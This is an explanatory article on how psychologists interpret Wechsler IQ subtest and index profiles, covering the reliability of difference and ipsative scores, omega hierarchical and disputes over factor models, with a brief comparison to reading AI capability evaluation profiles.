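# Subtest profile interpretation in IQ testing and the reading of AI capability profiles

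## How psychologists came to read meaning into IQ subtest profiles

Subtest profile interpretation means treating a person's relatively high and low scores on the parts of an intelligence test as signs of particular strengths, weaknesses or disorders. Psychologists have done this for about eighty years, mostly with the tests that David Wechsler, an American clinical psychologist, began publishing in 1939. Most researchers who checked the practice found it inadequate, though it has serious defenders and many school psychologists still use it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish score profiles for their models, and readers may be tempted to interpret them in much the same way.

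*WISC-V Score Report*, a sample printout from the fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, describes a child with a full-scale IQ of 97, which is close to average. The five scores listed below it are uneven.

| Index | Subtests behind it | Score | 95% interval | Distance from the child's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Comprehension | Similarities, Vocabulary | 106 | 98–113 | +8.4 |
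| Visual Spatial | Block Design, Visual Puzzles | 111 | 102–118 | +13.4 |
| Fluid Reasoning | Matrix Reasoning, Figure Weights | 94 | 87–102 | −3.6 |
| Working Memory | Digit Span, Picture Span | 82 | 76–91 | −15.6 |
| Processing Speed | Coding, Symbol Search | 95 | 87–105 | −2.6 |

The last column shows how far each score is from the average of the five, 97.6. An examiner who has this table and a teacher's complaint that the child forgets instructions might conclude that the child is good with shapes and words but has trouble holding information in mind, which is why instructions with several steps go wrong. The examiner might then recommend looking into an attention disorder and, in the meantime, suggest that the teacher write instructions down and use diagrams.

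The story is useful if true, but a score of 82 is not enough to support it. That score puts the child at the 12th percentile, so roughly 88 in 100 children of the same age score higher. This is a level claim, which compares one score with a fixed standard. The story depends on a difference claim, that this child is worse at working memory than at other things. It also requires that the gap is not just chance, that the low score reflects working memory in particular and not general ability, that most children don't have a similar gap, and that the gap will still be there next year. Finally, the examiner has to be able to use the gap in diagnosis or teaching.

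### How a Wechsler battery works

A battery is a set of short tests, or subtests, that an examiner gives to one person. In Vocabulary, the child explains what words mean. In Block Design, the child copies patterns with colored blocks, and in Digit Span, the child repeats strings of numbers. The main WISC-V battery has ten subtests, two for each of the five index scores in the table. Seven of the ten also count toward the full-scale IQ. With all the optional extras, the test can produce 35 separate scores (Watkins and Canivez, 2022, *Assessing the Psychometric Utility of IQ Scores*).

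A child's raw count of right answers means little until it is compared with other children's. So the publisher first gives the test to a large sample of children and draws up norms, tables that convert a raw count into a standing among children of the same age. Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler scales, is doing this in Canada for the next edition. Its *WISC 6 Canadian Edition Standardization Study (Examiner)* schedules the testing from spring 2026 to early 2027. The new edition comes from the United States, so Pearson needs to know how Canadian children perform on it.

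The norms give each subtest a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Index scores and the full-scale IQ have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. About two thirds of children score within one standard deviation of the mean, which is between 7 and 13 on a subtest or between 85 and 115 on an index.

Scores of this kind are normative, meaning that they express a child's standing relative to a population. The last column of the table holds ipsative scores, which express each result as a distance from the same child's average. An ipsative "weakness" can still be a high normative score. A child with four indexes at 130 and one at 115 has a "weakness" of 12 points on the lowest index, but still scores higher on it than about 84 percent of the population. Ipsative scores also omit the child's overall level, so adding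 15 points to every index of the sample child would leave the last column unchanged.

### Correlation, reliability and the general factor

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose two tests have the same mean and standard deviation and correlate at 0.5. Children who score 10 points above the mean on the first test will score, on average, 5 points above it on the second. Their average on the second test would be 10 points above the mean if the correlation were 1, and equal to the mean if it were 0.

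Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between people and not measurement error. Statisticians measure variation by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which for an index score is 15 × 15 = 225. If the reliability is 0.92, then 207 of those 225 units are real differences and 18 are error. The square root of 18 is 4.24. This is the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in one person's score, and it is the figure that the sample printout gives for Working Memory. In general:

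standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If the child could take the test over and over without learning from it or getting tired, about two thirds of the scores would fall within 4.24 points of the child's long-run average. The interval of 76 to 91 in the table is lopsided around 82 because very low scores are a bit more likely than others to include bad luck. The calculation therefore moves the estimate toward the mean, to 100 + 0.92 × (82 − 100) = 83.4, and builds the interval around that number.

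Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Test for Children, Fifth Edition (WISC-V)* lists average reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.93 for the main index scores and a corrected correlation of 0.92 between full-scale IQs from two sittings. These are good figures for scores read one at a time.

The last term is the general factor, or g. Children who do well on Vocabulary also tend to do well on Block Design and Digit Span, although the tasks look very different. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, developed factor analysis in 1904 to study this pattern. It is a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many tests, and g is the dimension that all the tests share. Watkins and Canivez reworked the publisher's factor results for the WISC-V and found that all ten subtests were related to g, from 0.36 for Coding to 0.70 for Vocabulary. A low score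 on Digit Span therefore partly reflects g, as does a low score on any other subtest in the battery.

### From psychiatric diagnosis to "intelligent testing"

Clinicians were measuring uneven test performance before Wechsler's subtests existed. The Stanford-Binet, the leading American intelligence test of the time, grouped its questions by age level, and a child might fail some questions for seven-year-olds but pass some for ten-year-olds. Psychologists called this spread "scatter". By 1937 they had proposed enough ways to measure it that Albert Harris and David Shakow published a review of the measures' clinical significance.

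Wechsler's first test, the Wechsler-Bellevue of 1939, made profile interpretation much easier. Each subtest had its own score on a common scale, so an examiner could draw the results as a line with peaks and dips. Wechsler saw the tests primarily as clinical instruments but warned against relying on them too heavily. Wechsler wrote in 1939 that when a person's life history conflicts with the scores, the examiner should pause "before attempting a classification on the basis of tests alone".

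David Rapaport, Merton Gill and Roy Schafer, who worked at the Menninger Clinic in Kansas, turned the peaks and dips into a diagnostic system in *Diagnostic Psychological Testing* (1945–46). They assigned a mental function to each subtest, such as attention to Digit Span and judgment to Comprehension, a set of questions about everyday situations and social rules. They then measured how far each score fell from a baseline, often the person's Vocabulary score, because they thought mental illness disturbed vocabulary least. Different sets of drops suggested different disorders. *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-V* (Kaufman, Raiford and Coalson, 2016) collects some of this school's readings. Failing easy Comprehension questions could mean schizophrenia or psychotic depression. A dip in Information, a test of general knowledge, alongside adequate Comprehension indicated a hysteric reaction. A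 peak in Picture Completion, where the person spots what is missing from a drawing, suggested a paranoid trend.

This style was still in use in 1968, when Allison, Blatt and Zimet described people with high Digit Span and low Digit Symbol (a speeded copying task) as essentially depressed and trying to ward off the feeling. Other examiners in the 1970s avoided psychoanalysis but read single scores just as freely, a practice Kaufman and colleagues call "stupid testing". They took an 8 on Picture Completion to mean that a child had trouble telling essential from nonessential details, and an 11 on Comprehension to mean good social maturity, though both scores are within one standard deviation of the mean.

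Alan Kaufman, the first author of that book, did more than anyone to replace it. He had trained in reliability and factor analysis, and he worked under Wechsler on the WISC-R, the 1974 revision of the children's scale. The other half of the method came from his wife, Nadeen Kaufman, who was studying learning disabilities at Columbia University. In the clinic there, students interviewed the parents in the morning, tested the child, formed hypotheses over lunch, tested some more, and by the end of the day gave the parents a list of things to try. They looked for consistent strengths and weaknesses and asked whether learning was breaking down in taking in information, making sense of it, storing it, or getting it out again.

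*Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R* (1979) joined the two, and a 1994 edition carried the approach over to the next version of the test, the WISC-III. The procedure works from the most general score down to the most specific:

1. The examiner reports the full-scale IQ with its percentile and margin of error, as a first summary that later steps may qualify.
2. The examiner compares the broad scores below it (the Verbal and Performance IQs in 1979, joined by four index scores in the WISC-III) and checks whether the gaps are larger than measurement error would explain.
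3. The examiner averages the child's subtest scores and marks any that lies about three points or more from that average as a relative strength or weakness.
4. The examiner looks for an ability that several of the high subtests, or several of the low ones, have in common.
5. The examiner checks the resulting hypothesis against the child's background, behavior during testing and results on other tests, and drops it if they don't agree.

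The sample child's scores illustrate the third and fourth steps. The ten subtest scores add up to 96, an average of 9.6, and the two working memory subtests add up to 14. If the child got a 6 on Digit Span and an 8 on Picture Span, only Digit Span is at least three points below that average. Under Kaufman's method, the examiner would then ask what Digit Span shares with the child's other lower scores, which might be short-term memory, attention, or ease with numbers, and would pick further tests to tell these apart.

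Profile interpretation was meant to help the child. Kaufman's opening paragraph in 1979 played down global scores and described the test as a "dynamic helping agent" rather than a tool for placement or labeling. In *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-V* he adds that the books of that decade were meant to bring some empirical order to profile reading, take account of measurement error, and move the field away from psychoanalytic interpretation. By that standard the method was an improvement, because examiners needed a statistical test before they could call anything a weakness and more than one piece of evidence before they could say what the weakness was.

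Kaufman himself now says that the method's weakness was in naming the abilities. The "shared abilities" of the fourth step came from theories that were popular in the 1970s, including J. P. Guilford's, which had well over a hundred separate abilities. Nobody had validated these shared abilities, which Kaufman calls placeholders, and most of the theories soon went out of fashion. So an examiner who followed the method correctly could have decent statistical grounds for saying that some of a child's scores were low for that child, but hardly any for saying what those scores measured. By 1990 a group of critics was urging psychologists to "just say no" to subtest analysis.

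### Index scores and patterns of strengths and weaknesses

Many defenders of profile reading responded by interpreting index scores instead of subtest scores. An index score combines at least two subtests, so it usually contains less error than any one of them. By the 1990s there was also a better theory of what the indexes might measure, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges mental abilities in three layers. *Accounting for Intraindividual Profiles in the Wechsler Intelligence Scales Improves the Prediction* counts more than 80 narrow abilities in the bottom layer and up to 17 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, in the middle one. The top layer has only the general factor. The WISC-V indexes correspond roughly to broad abilities.

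Some psychologists went further and argued that the indexes should often take priority over the IQ. Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002), in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*, advise examiners to give the full-scale IQ less weight when a child's index scores differ significantly, because in that case a single number doesn't show what the child can and can't do. The publisher's WISC-V manual also suggests comparing the indexes with one another and with the full-scale IQ to find strengths and weaknesses.

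Dawn Flanagan, Kevin McGrew and Samuel Ortiz developed cross-battery assessment, which starts from the theory and selects subtests to fit it. No single battery covers all the broad abilities well, so the examiner combines subtests from several, aiming for at least two different measures of each ability that matters for the case.

Patterns of strengths and weaknesses (PSW) is a family of methods for deciding whether a child has a specific learning disability. American schools had long looked for a gap between a child's IQ and school achievement. After Congress revised the special education law in 2004, federal rules let them look for a pattern in the child's performance instead. The main versions are Hale and Fiorello's concordance-discordance model, Jack Naglieri's discrepancy/consistency method and Flanagan's dual discrepancy/consistency method. Their tests and cutoffs differ, but in all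 of them the examiner looks for a weak cognitive ability, a weak school subject that plausibly depends on it, and a cognitive strength well above both. The sample child, who scored 82 in Working Memory and 111 in Visual Spatial, might qualify with a low score in arithmetic.

Kaufman treated an uneven profile as a source of hypotheses, and the examiner was supposed to discard those that failed. Pattern of strengths and weaknesses (PSW) methods raised the stakes by making unevenness one of the criteria for identifying a learning disability. A child who scores low on everything does not meet that criterion, however poorly they read, and a difference of a few points between two indexes can affect whether a child gets special education.

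### How common the practice is

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 354 school psychologists that Pfeiffer and colleagues published in 2000, in which 89% said they used profile information from the WISC-III. According to Fiorello and colleagues, that meant index scores, subtest profiles "or both", so the figure doesn't show how many interpreted single subtests.

Profile reading was still common two decades later. In a 2020 survey by Kranzler and colleagues, cited by Watkins and Canivez, most school psychologists routinely compared a child's scores with one another to find strengths and weaknesses. A more recent but much smaller survey, of 77 school psychologists from sixteen states, covered only how they identified learning disabilities. About 53% had used a pattern of strengths and weaknesses (PSW) method for this, but only 18% used one most often, while 65% still relied mainly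 on the older method of looking for a gap between IQ and achievement.

Psychologists did change other habits over the same years. Benson, Floyd and colleagues (2019), in *Test use and assessment practices of school psychologists in the United States*, found in a 2017 national survey that practitioners had replaced many poorly supported tests with better ones. Profile reading may have persisted partly because of how psychologists are trained. Farmer, McGill and colleagues (2021), in *Why Questionable Assessment Practices Remain Popular in School Psychology*, point to assessment textbooks, which still teach profile analysis and play down the full-scale IQ.

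### AI capability evaluations

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer or outside tester gives an AI model, under stated conditions, to find out what it can do. The tasks for one subject or risk area, such as biology, computer hacking or AI research, produce a domain score, and a model's domain scores make up its capability profile. Testers often want to support a level claim, for instance that the model is still below some threshold of danger. But a reader who sees 70% in biology and 40% in hacking may well conclude that the model is better at biology, which is a difference claim like the one about the child's working memory. The claim about the model has weaker support, because AI models have no equivalent of the child's same-age peers to put the two tests on a common scale, and the hacking test may simply be harder. Even with a common scale, the reader would still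 need to know how much of the gap is error and whether the two scores measure separate abilities.

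## Why the difference between two scores is less reliable than either score

An examiner compares a child's working memory with their ability at visual puzzles by subtracting one score from the other. Both scores contain error, and subtraction doesn't remove it because a lucky guess on one test is unrelated to a lapse of attention on the other. What the two scores have in common, which in an intelligence battery is mainly the general factor, is removed, so the difference keeps the error of both scores but only part of the real information.

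### Deriving the formula

Take two subtests with the usual standard deviation of 3, and so a variance of 9. Suppose that each has a reliability of 0.80 and that they correlate at 0.60. The 9 units of variance in each subtest then have three sources:

- 5.4 units (60%) come from real differences between children that affect both subtests.
- 1.8 units (20%) come from real differences that affect only this subtest.
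- 1.8 units (20%) are error.

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the 5.4 shared units. That leaves 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 units of real difference and 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 units of error. Half of the variation in the difference is error, so the difference has a reliability of 0.50, compared with 0.80 for each subtest.

The same reasoning works for any two scores with equal spread. Write V for the variance of each score, r₁ and r₂ for the two reliabilities, and r for the correlation. The variance of the difference is 2V(1 − r), which shrinks as the scores have more in common. The error variance is V(1 − r₁) + V(1 − r₂), as long as the errors on the two tests are unrelated. Reliability is 1 minus the error's share of the total, and V drops out:

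reliability of a difference = (average of the two reliabilities − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

The numerator of the formula is the real variation in an average score minus the variation that both scores share. The denominator is the total variation, including error, minus the same shared part. If two tests don't correlate, there is no shared variation to subtract, and the reliability of the difference equals the average of the two reliabilities. If they correlate as highly as their reliabilities allow, they measure the same thing and the difference is pure error. Any positive correlation puts the reliability of the difference below the average of the two reliabilities. It is usually below both, though when one test is much more reliable than the other, the difference can be slightly more reliable than the weaker test.

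A correlation of 0.60 is a little high for most pairs of Wechsler subtests. In *The Validity of WISC-V Profiles of Strengths and Weaknesses*, de Jong (2023) estimated that general ability accounts for about 44% of the variance in the American WISC-V subtests, excluding the two for Processing Speed. The broad ability behind each index accounts for about another 12%. Two subtests from the same index would then correlate at roughly 0.56, and two from different indexes at roughly 0.44. If each subtest had a reliability of 0.80, the difference between two scores would have a reliability of about 0.55 within an index and 0.64 between indexes. Both are better than 0.50 but still poor for a decision about one child.

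### Differences between composite scores

Differences between composite scores are more reliable than differences between subtest scores because composites contain less error. Suppose two composites have reliabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 and correlate at 0.55. Their average reliability is 0.92, so the difference between them has a reliability of (0.92 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.82.

The margin of error for the difference comes from adding the two scores' error variances. With a standard deviation of 15, the first composite has an error variance of 225 × 0.12 = 27 and the second has 225 × 0.04 = 9. The sum is 36, so the standard error of the difference is √36 = 6.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 11.8 points. If a child's two abilities were equal, the gap between the scores would be smaller than that in about 95 of 100 testings.

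*Cognitive Profile Analysis in School Psychology* (McGill, Dombrowski and Canivez, 2018) gives a margin of 12.47 points for these figures, calculated as 1.96 × 15 × √(1 − 0.82). But 15 is the standard deviation of a single score, and the difference between these two composites has a standard deviation of 14.2. The mistake is small and doesn't affect the paper's argument.

The margin of error for a difference between two test scores depends only on how accurate each test is, not on the correlation between them. A high correlation makes the difference less reliable because real gaps are smaller and rarer, so error accounts for more of the gaps that examiners see. A very large gap can be trustworthy even when differences between the same two tests are generally unreliable.

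The sample child from the WISC-V printout scored 29 points higher on Visual Spatial than on Working Memory. Working Memory has a reliability of 0.92. Even if Visual Spatial had a reliability of only 0.88, the lowest figure Pearson lists for the main indexes, the margin for measurement error would be about 13 points. An examiner who compares all five indexes and picks the widest gap needs a larger margin, because the widest of ten gaps is often large by chance. If all five indexes had a reliability of 0.88, that margin would be about 20 points. This child's widest gap is still larger than that, so measurement error is a poor explanation for it.

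Measurement error could easily explain some of the other differences. Verbal Comprehension is 12 points above Fluid Reasoning. That is just over the margin for a single comparison if both indexes have a reliability of 0.92 (11.8 points), but under it if both have 0.88 (14.4 points).

Even a statistically significant gap is probably smaller than it looks. For the two subtests with reliabilities of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.60, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points and the 95% margin is 3.7, so a gap of 4 points is significant. But half of the variation in these differences is error, so children with an observed gap of 4 points have, on average, a real gap of 2. An examiner who reports the full 4 points as a weakness is probably overstating it.

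### Subtracting the child's own average

In Kaufman's method, examiners mostly compare each subtest score with the child's own average. The psychologist Raymond Cattell named such scores "ipsative" in 1944, from the Latin for "self". Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, describes Cattell's three kinds of unit: ipsative scores, normative scores, and raw scores, which depend on no other score.

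Ipsative scores add up to the same total for everyone. When the examiner subtracts the child's own average from each score, that total is zero, because the scores above the average exceed it by as much as the scores below fall short. The sample child's five distances sum to zero.

No ipsative score can change alone. Suppose the child retakes the test and gains 10 points on Working Memory but scores the same on every other index. The average rises by 2 points, so the ipsative score for Working Memory rises by only 8, from −15.6 to −7.6, and the other four each fall by 2. The child now appears relatively worse at vocabulary and visual puzzles despite doing just as well on them as before. Errors spread in the same way, so one lucky guess on Digit Span slightly lowers the ipsative score on every other subtest.

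The fixed total also changes how the scores correlate. Subtests in an intelligence battery correlate positively, but if their ipsative scores must sum to zero, a high score on one subtest requires a low score on another. Clemans notes that more than half of the correlations among ipsative scores are typically negative. A researcher could mistake these negative correlations for evidence that people who are stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in others, but the arithmetic alone would produce them.

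Subtracting each person's average from their scores also removes information about how people compare with one another on a test. Clemans illustrates this with ten invented graduate students who have scores for an entrance examination, college grades, personal adjustment and years of graduate study, all on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One student scored 58 on the examination and another scored 50. The first did even better on grades and adjustment, while the second did badly on both. Subtracting each student's average changes the first student's examination score to −1.5 and the second's to about +4.3, which reverses their ranking.

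All ten students were in their first year, so their scores for years of study were identical. In ipsative form, years of study became the measure on which they differed most, with a standard deviation of 7.3, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 for the other three. This happened because an ipsative score is the original score minus the student's own average, and those averages varied widely. Clemans did not dispute that ipsative scores can be useful. They preserve the order of one person's scores, but they can't show who is better at something.

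Even that order means little unless the scores start on a common scale. Averaging an entrance examination score of 700 with a grade average of 3.8 would be meaningless, and subtracting the second from the first would make every student look far stronger on the examination than in grades. Wechsler's norms put subtest scores on a common scale.

An ipsative score, which is a subtest score minus the person's average across all the subtests, has the same reliability problem as a difference between two subtests. An average of ten subtests is a steadier baseline than any one of them, but it also contains most of what the subtests share, so subtracting it removes most of the shared real variation. If all the subtests have the same reliability and the same correlation with one another, these two effects balance exactly, and the reliability formula is the same as for a simple difference. Subtests with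 reliabilities of 0.80 and correlations of 0.60 again give a reliability of 0.50.

For those subtests, the standard error of an ipsative score in a set of ten is about 1.3 points. Kaufman's cutoff of about three points is therefore strict enough for one subtest chosen in advance, since a child with no real strengths or weaknesses would reach it less than 2% of the time. But the examiner checks all ten, and the chance that at least one reaches the cutoff by luck is about one in six.

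### McDermott's tests of ipsative scores

In 1990 Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting told psychologists to "just say no" to subtest analysis. They argued partly that ipsative scores, which subtract a child's average from each subtest score, remove most of the general factor, the part of the battery with the best evidence behind it. In 1992 they and two colleagues compared ipsative scores with the ordinary scores they came from, using the WISC-R norm sample of 2,200 American children, and found that the ipsative scores were less reliable.

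They then asked whether individual strengths and weaknesses lasted. Watkins and Canivez, in *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite*, describe the two groups of children. One had 303 randomly selected children who took the WISC-R twice in studies to validate the test. The other had 189 children whom schools tested twice to decide their eligibility for special education. The team classified each child's relative strengths and weaknesses from their high and low subtests at both sittings and counted how often the classifications agreed.

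Agreement was near chance in both groups, meaning that a child's first result was almost no help in predicting the second. If 10% of children show a weakness on Digit Span at each sitting, and the two results are unrelated, then 10% of those who showed the weakness the first time will show it again by luck. The result in the random group rules out the explanation that only children with learning difficulties have unstable profiles.

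This is worse than the formula predicts. With an ipsative reliability of 0.50 and a cutoff of three points, about 5% of children would show a weakness on any given subtest, and roughly a quarter of those would show it again at a second sitting, well above the 5% expected by chance. Children who score close to the cutoff can't explain the whole shortfall, because the estimate of a quarter already allows for them. A likelier cause is that publishers usually calculate reliability from a single sitting, so their figures don't reflect the effects of a bad night's sleep, a different examiner or what a child remembers from the first sitting. Over longer intervals, real development also changes the profile. Watkins and Canivez found the same instability in the next edition of the test, the WISC-III.

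Defenders of profile analysis gained reliability by moving from subtests to index scores, since the 0.82 in the composite example is much higher than 0.50. Lecerf, Doll and Bastien (2024), in *L'analyse du profil dans le WISC-V*, examined how reliable the profile is in the current edition, whose interpretive procedure covers indexes as well as subtests. They concluded that ipsative analysis is inappropriate. The difference formula alone doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because some index gaps are too large for error to plausibly explain. Whether such a gap reflects the ability named on the index is a separate question.

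Kaufman answered the reliability objection by saying that an examiner should never rely on the gap alone. In the 1994 edition of the book, Kaufman argued that a pattern supported by other information "becomes reliable by virtue of its cross-validation". This is partly right, because if the child also does badly on a separate memory test, the two results together are better evidence than either one, just as a composite is more accurate than a subtest. Watkins and Canivez reply that examiners usually combine the evidence informally, and that research on clinical judgment has found psychologists especially prone to error when they do. An examiner could make such an error with the sample child. The teacher had already complained about forgotten instructions, so a low Digit Span score would seem to confirm the complaint, while an average one might lead the examiner to explain the problem by attention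 or motivation instead. The second source is a check only if the examiner says beforehand what result would count against the hypothesis.

### When differences are reliable

Differences are reliable when both tests are accurate and they correlate weakly. The table applies the formula to pairs of tests with equal reliabilities.

| Reliability of each test | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.30 | Correlation 0.60 | Correlation 0.80 |
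|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90, which most psychologists would consider good, but correlate at 0.80, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.50. Less reliable tests that correlate at 0.30 can give a considerably more reliable difference.

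Some pairs of Wechsler subtests come close to the favorable case. Vocabulary, which tests word knowledge, and Coding, which tests copying speed, correlate with the general factor at 0.70 and 0.36. If that factor were all they shared, they would correlate with each other at about 0.70 × 0.36 = 0.25. If each also had a reliability of 0.80, the difference between their scores would have a reliability of 0.73. An examiner therefore has better grounds for comparing a child's Vocabulary score with Coding than with Similarities, which belongs to the same index as Vocabulary.

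Making the tests longer also helps, but slowly. If the two subtests with a difference reliability of 0.50 were twice as long, with new items of the same quality, that reliability would rise to 0.67. To reach 0.90, they would have to be nine times as long, which is too long for most seven-year-olds.

Some researchers have tried to get more reliable differences out of the existing subtests. Frazier, Youngstrom and colleagues (2004), in *Increasing the reliability of ipsative interpretations in neuropsychology*, compared several statistical methods, including reliable component analysis, which replaces the usual index scores with weighted sums of subtests. The weights are chosen to make the sums as reliable as possible while keeping them uncorrelated with one another. This sets the correlation in the formula to zero, so a difference between two of the new scores is as reliable as the scores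 themselves. Caruso, Witkiewitz and colleagues (2001), in *The Frequency of Reliable Component Difference Scores for the Wechsler Intelligence Scale*, calculated such scores for the four WISC-III indexes and published tables of how often differences of each size occur, so that an examiner could look up whether a child's gap was unusual.

The method makes the difference between two scores more reliable, but it also makes it harder to say what each score measures. Verbal comprehension and processing speed correlate in real children, so a verbal score that has no correlation with speed can't be quite the same thing as verbal comprehension.

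## How much of a score is separate from general ability

The sample child's 29-point gap between Visual Spatial and Working Memory is too wide for measurement error to explain, but weak working memory may not be the cause. The Working Memory score combines Digit Span and Picture Span, a test of memory for pictures, and a child can do badly on those two tasks for several reasons. Factor analysis can estimate how much each reason contributes to the differences between children's scores.

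### Dividing up a subtest

In the publisher's model of the WISC-V, the general factor influences five broad abilities, and each of these influences two of the ten main subtests. The strength of each link is called a loading, which in this model works like a correlation. The American figures that de Jong reports imply loadings of about 0.78 for Digit Span on working memory and about 0.83 for working memory on the general factor.

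Squaring a loading gives a share of variance, so the variance in Digit Span divides up as follows:

- Working memory as a whole accounts for 0.78² = 61%.
- The general factor acts on Digit Span through working memory, so its loading is 0.78 × 0.83 = 0.65 and its share is 42%.
- The other 19% of the 61% is the part of working memory that is separate from the general factor.
- That leaves 39%. Digit Span has a reliability of 0.91, so 9% is error, and the remaining 30% is real variation that Digit Span doesn't share with the other subtests.

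Digit Span's loading of 0.78 includes variance from general ability, so an examiner who looks only at that number may wrongly conclude that the subtest mostly measures working memory as a distinct ability. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* compares this mistake to misreading a power line that runs from a large plant through a small one to a city. The line into the city carries a lot of power, but the small plant generates little of it. When a broad ability loads above about 0.71 on the general factor, more than half of its variance comes from that factor. This is true of every broad ability in the American WISC-V except processing speed.

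The part of a score specific to one subtest averages 30% across the ten American subtests and reaches 48% for Figure Weights, a set of puzzles about balancing scales. Rapaport read Digit Span as a measure of attention and Comprehension as a measure of judgment. Such readings require knowing what the specific part measures, and for most subtests nobody does. Jacob Cohen factor-analyzed the first WISC in 1959 and concluded that its subtests were "quite inadequate" as a basis for them.

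### Omega hierarchical

Combining two subtests changes the proportions. The general factor and working memory raise or lower Digit Span and Picture Span together, so their loadings add up before squaring. The specific parts and the errors are unrelated, so only their variances add up. With each subtest's variance set to 1, the American figures give:

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of the index |
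|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (0.647 + 0.539)² | 1.41 | 47% |
| Working memory, apart from the general factor | (0.437 + 0.359)² | 0.63 | 21% |
| Specific to one subtest | 0.302 + 0.428 | 0.73 | 24% |
| Error | 0.090 + 0.150 | 0.24 | 8% |

The 21% is omega hierarchical for the Working Memory index. For any subscale, omega hierarchical is the share of a composite's variance that comes from its own broad ability alone, after removing the general factor:

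omega hierarchical = (sum of the subtests' separate loadings on their broad ability)² ÷ total variance of the composite

Watkins and Canivez interpret a score as a measure of a specific ability only if that ability accounts for at least 0.50 of the variation in the score, and they prefer 0.75. The next table gives the American shares for all five indexes. Its last two columns give omega hierarchical in the Dutch edition and in a clinical sample of 2,512 cases.

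| Index | General factor | Own ability (omega hierarchical) | Specific to its subtests | Error | Own ability, Dutch edition | Own ability, clinical sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal Comprehension | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Visual Spatial | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Fluid Reasoning | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Working Memory | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
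| Processing Speed | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Only Processing Speed reaches the minimum, and only in the American norm sample. By contrast, the general factor accounts for about 82% of the variance in the total score on all ten American subtests. McGill, Dombrowski and Canivez found similar values in the published estimates they tabulated for their 2018 review. The general factor's share of the total score was about 0.80 to 0.87. The figure for most broad abilities was far below 0.50, and for processing speed on the WISC-V it was about 0.5.

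Better scoring wouldn't help much. Watkins and Canivez calculated that the best possible weighting of the subtests could explain 87% of the variation in the general factor, but only 28% of the variation in the part of working memory that is separate from general ability, and 2% for the same part of fluid reasoning.

### What a low omega means

The minimum of 0.50 is a convention, and Watkins and Canivez acknowledge that no cutoff is universally accepted. Some researchers have accepted lower values, citing guidelines that Gilles Gignac helped write, but Gignac told Watkins and Canivez that those guidelines were for pure research, not clinical interpretation. The exact cutoff hardly matters for most indexes, because values like 0.14 or 0.21 would fail any standard close to 0.50. It matters more for Processing Speed, which passes in some samples and fails in others.

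Omega hierarchical is also not a pure measure of reliability, although psychologists often describe it as one. The Working Memory index has a reliability of 0.92, meaning that 8% of its variance is error. If only the general factor and working memory count as meaningful, the figure falls to 0.68, which Watkins and Canivez call omega. If only the separate part of working memory counts, it falls to 0.21. So when they describe the index as "insufficiently reliable for clinical decisions", they mean that a child's score mixes several things, not that it is mostly noise.

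Giving more tests of the same kind would make the index more reliable but would not raise omega hierarchical much. An unlimited number of memory subtests like these two would average out all the specific variance and error, but not the general factor, which affects every memory subtest. Omega hierarchical would therefore rise only to 0.63 ÷ (1.41 + 0.63) = 0.31.

An ability can be real even when its score has a low omega hierarchical value. The length of a person's left foot is real and easy to measure, but very little of it is separate from the length of the right one. In the publisher's American model, fluid reasoning is statistically identical to the general factor, so its index can measure reasoning well and still have an omega hierarchical of 0.01. However, an examiner can't treat the score as evidence about reasoning as distinct from general ability.

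### The dispute over the factors

Gary Canivez, Marley Watkins and their colleagues also doubt that the WISC-V measures five broad abilities. In the publisher's model, fluid reasoning and visual-spatial ability correlate at 0.88. Canivez's group found that merging the two, which leaves four broad abilities, fit the American data better. Other researchers reported similar results for the French and German editions. If Visual Spatial and Fluid Reasoning measure the same broad ability, the sample child's 17-point gap between them must come from the particular puzzles and from error.

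Researchers who defend the broad abilities object to the critics' statistical methods, especially the bifactor model. In the publisher's higher-order model, the general factor acts on subtests only through the broad abilities. In a bifactor model, it acts on every subtest directly, and the broad abilities account for some of the remaining variance. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* argues that the critics' methods assume that most of the variance belongs to a dominant general factor. *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* adds that bifactor models often have no unique solution unless the researcher imposes arbitrary restrictions. It interprets most of the evidence on the Wechsler scales as supporting several distinct but highly correlated broad abilities.

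The higher-order model is a restricted version of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model's raw fit is always at least as good and usually better. A fair comparison has to penalize this extra flexibility. Supporters of the bifactor model can cite its better fit in more than 90% of comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

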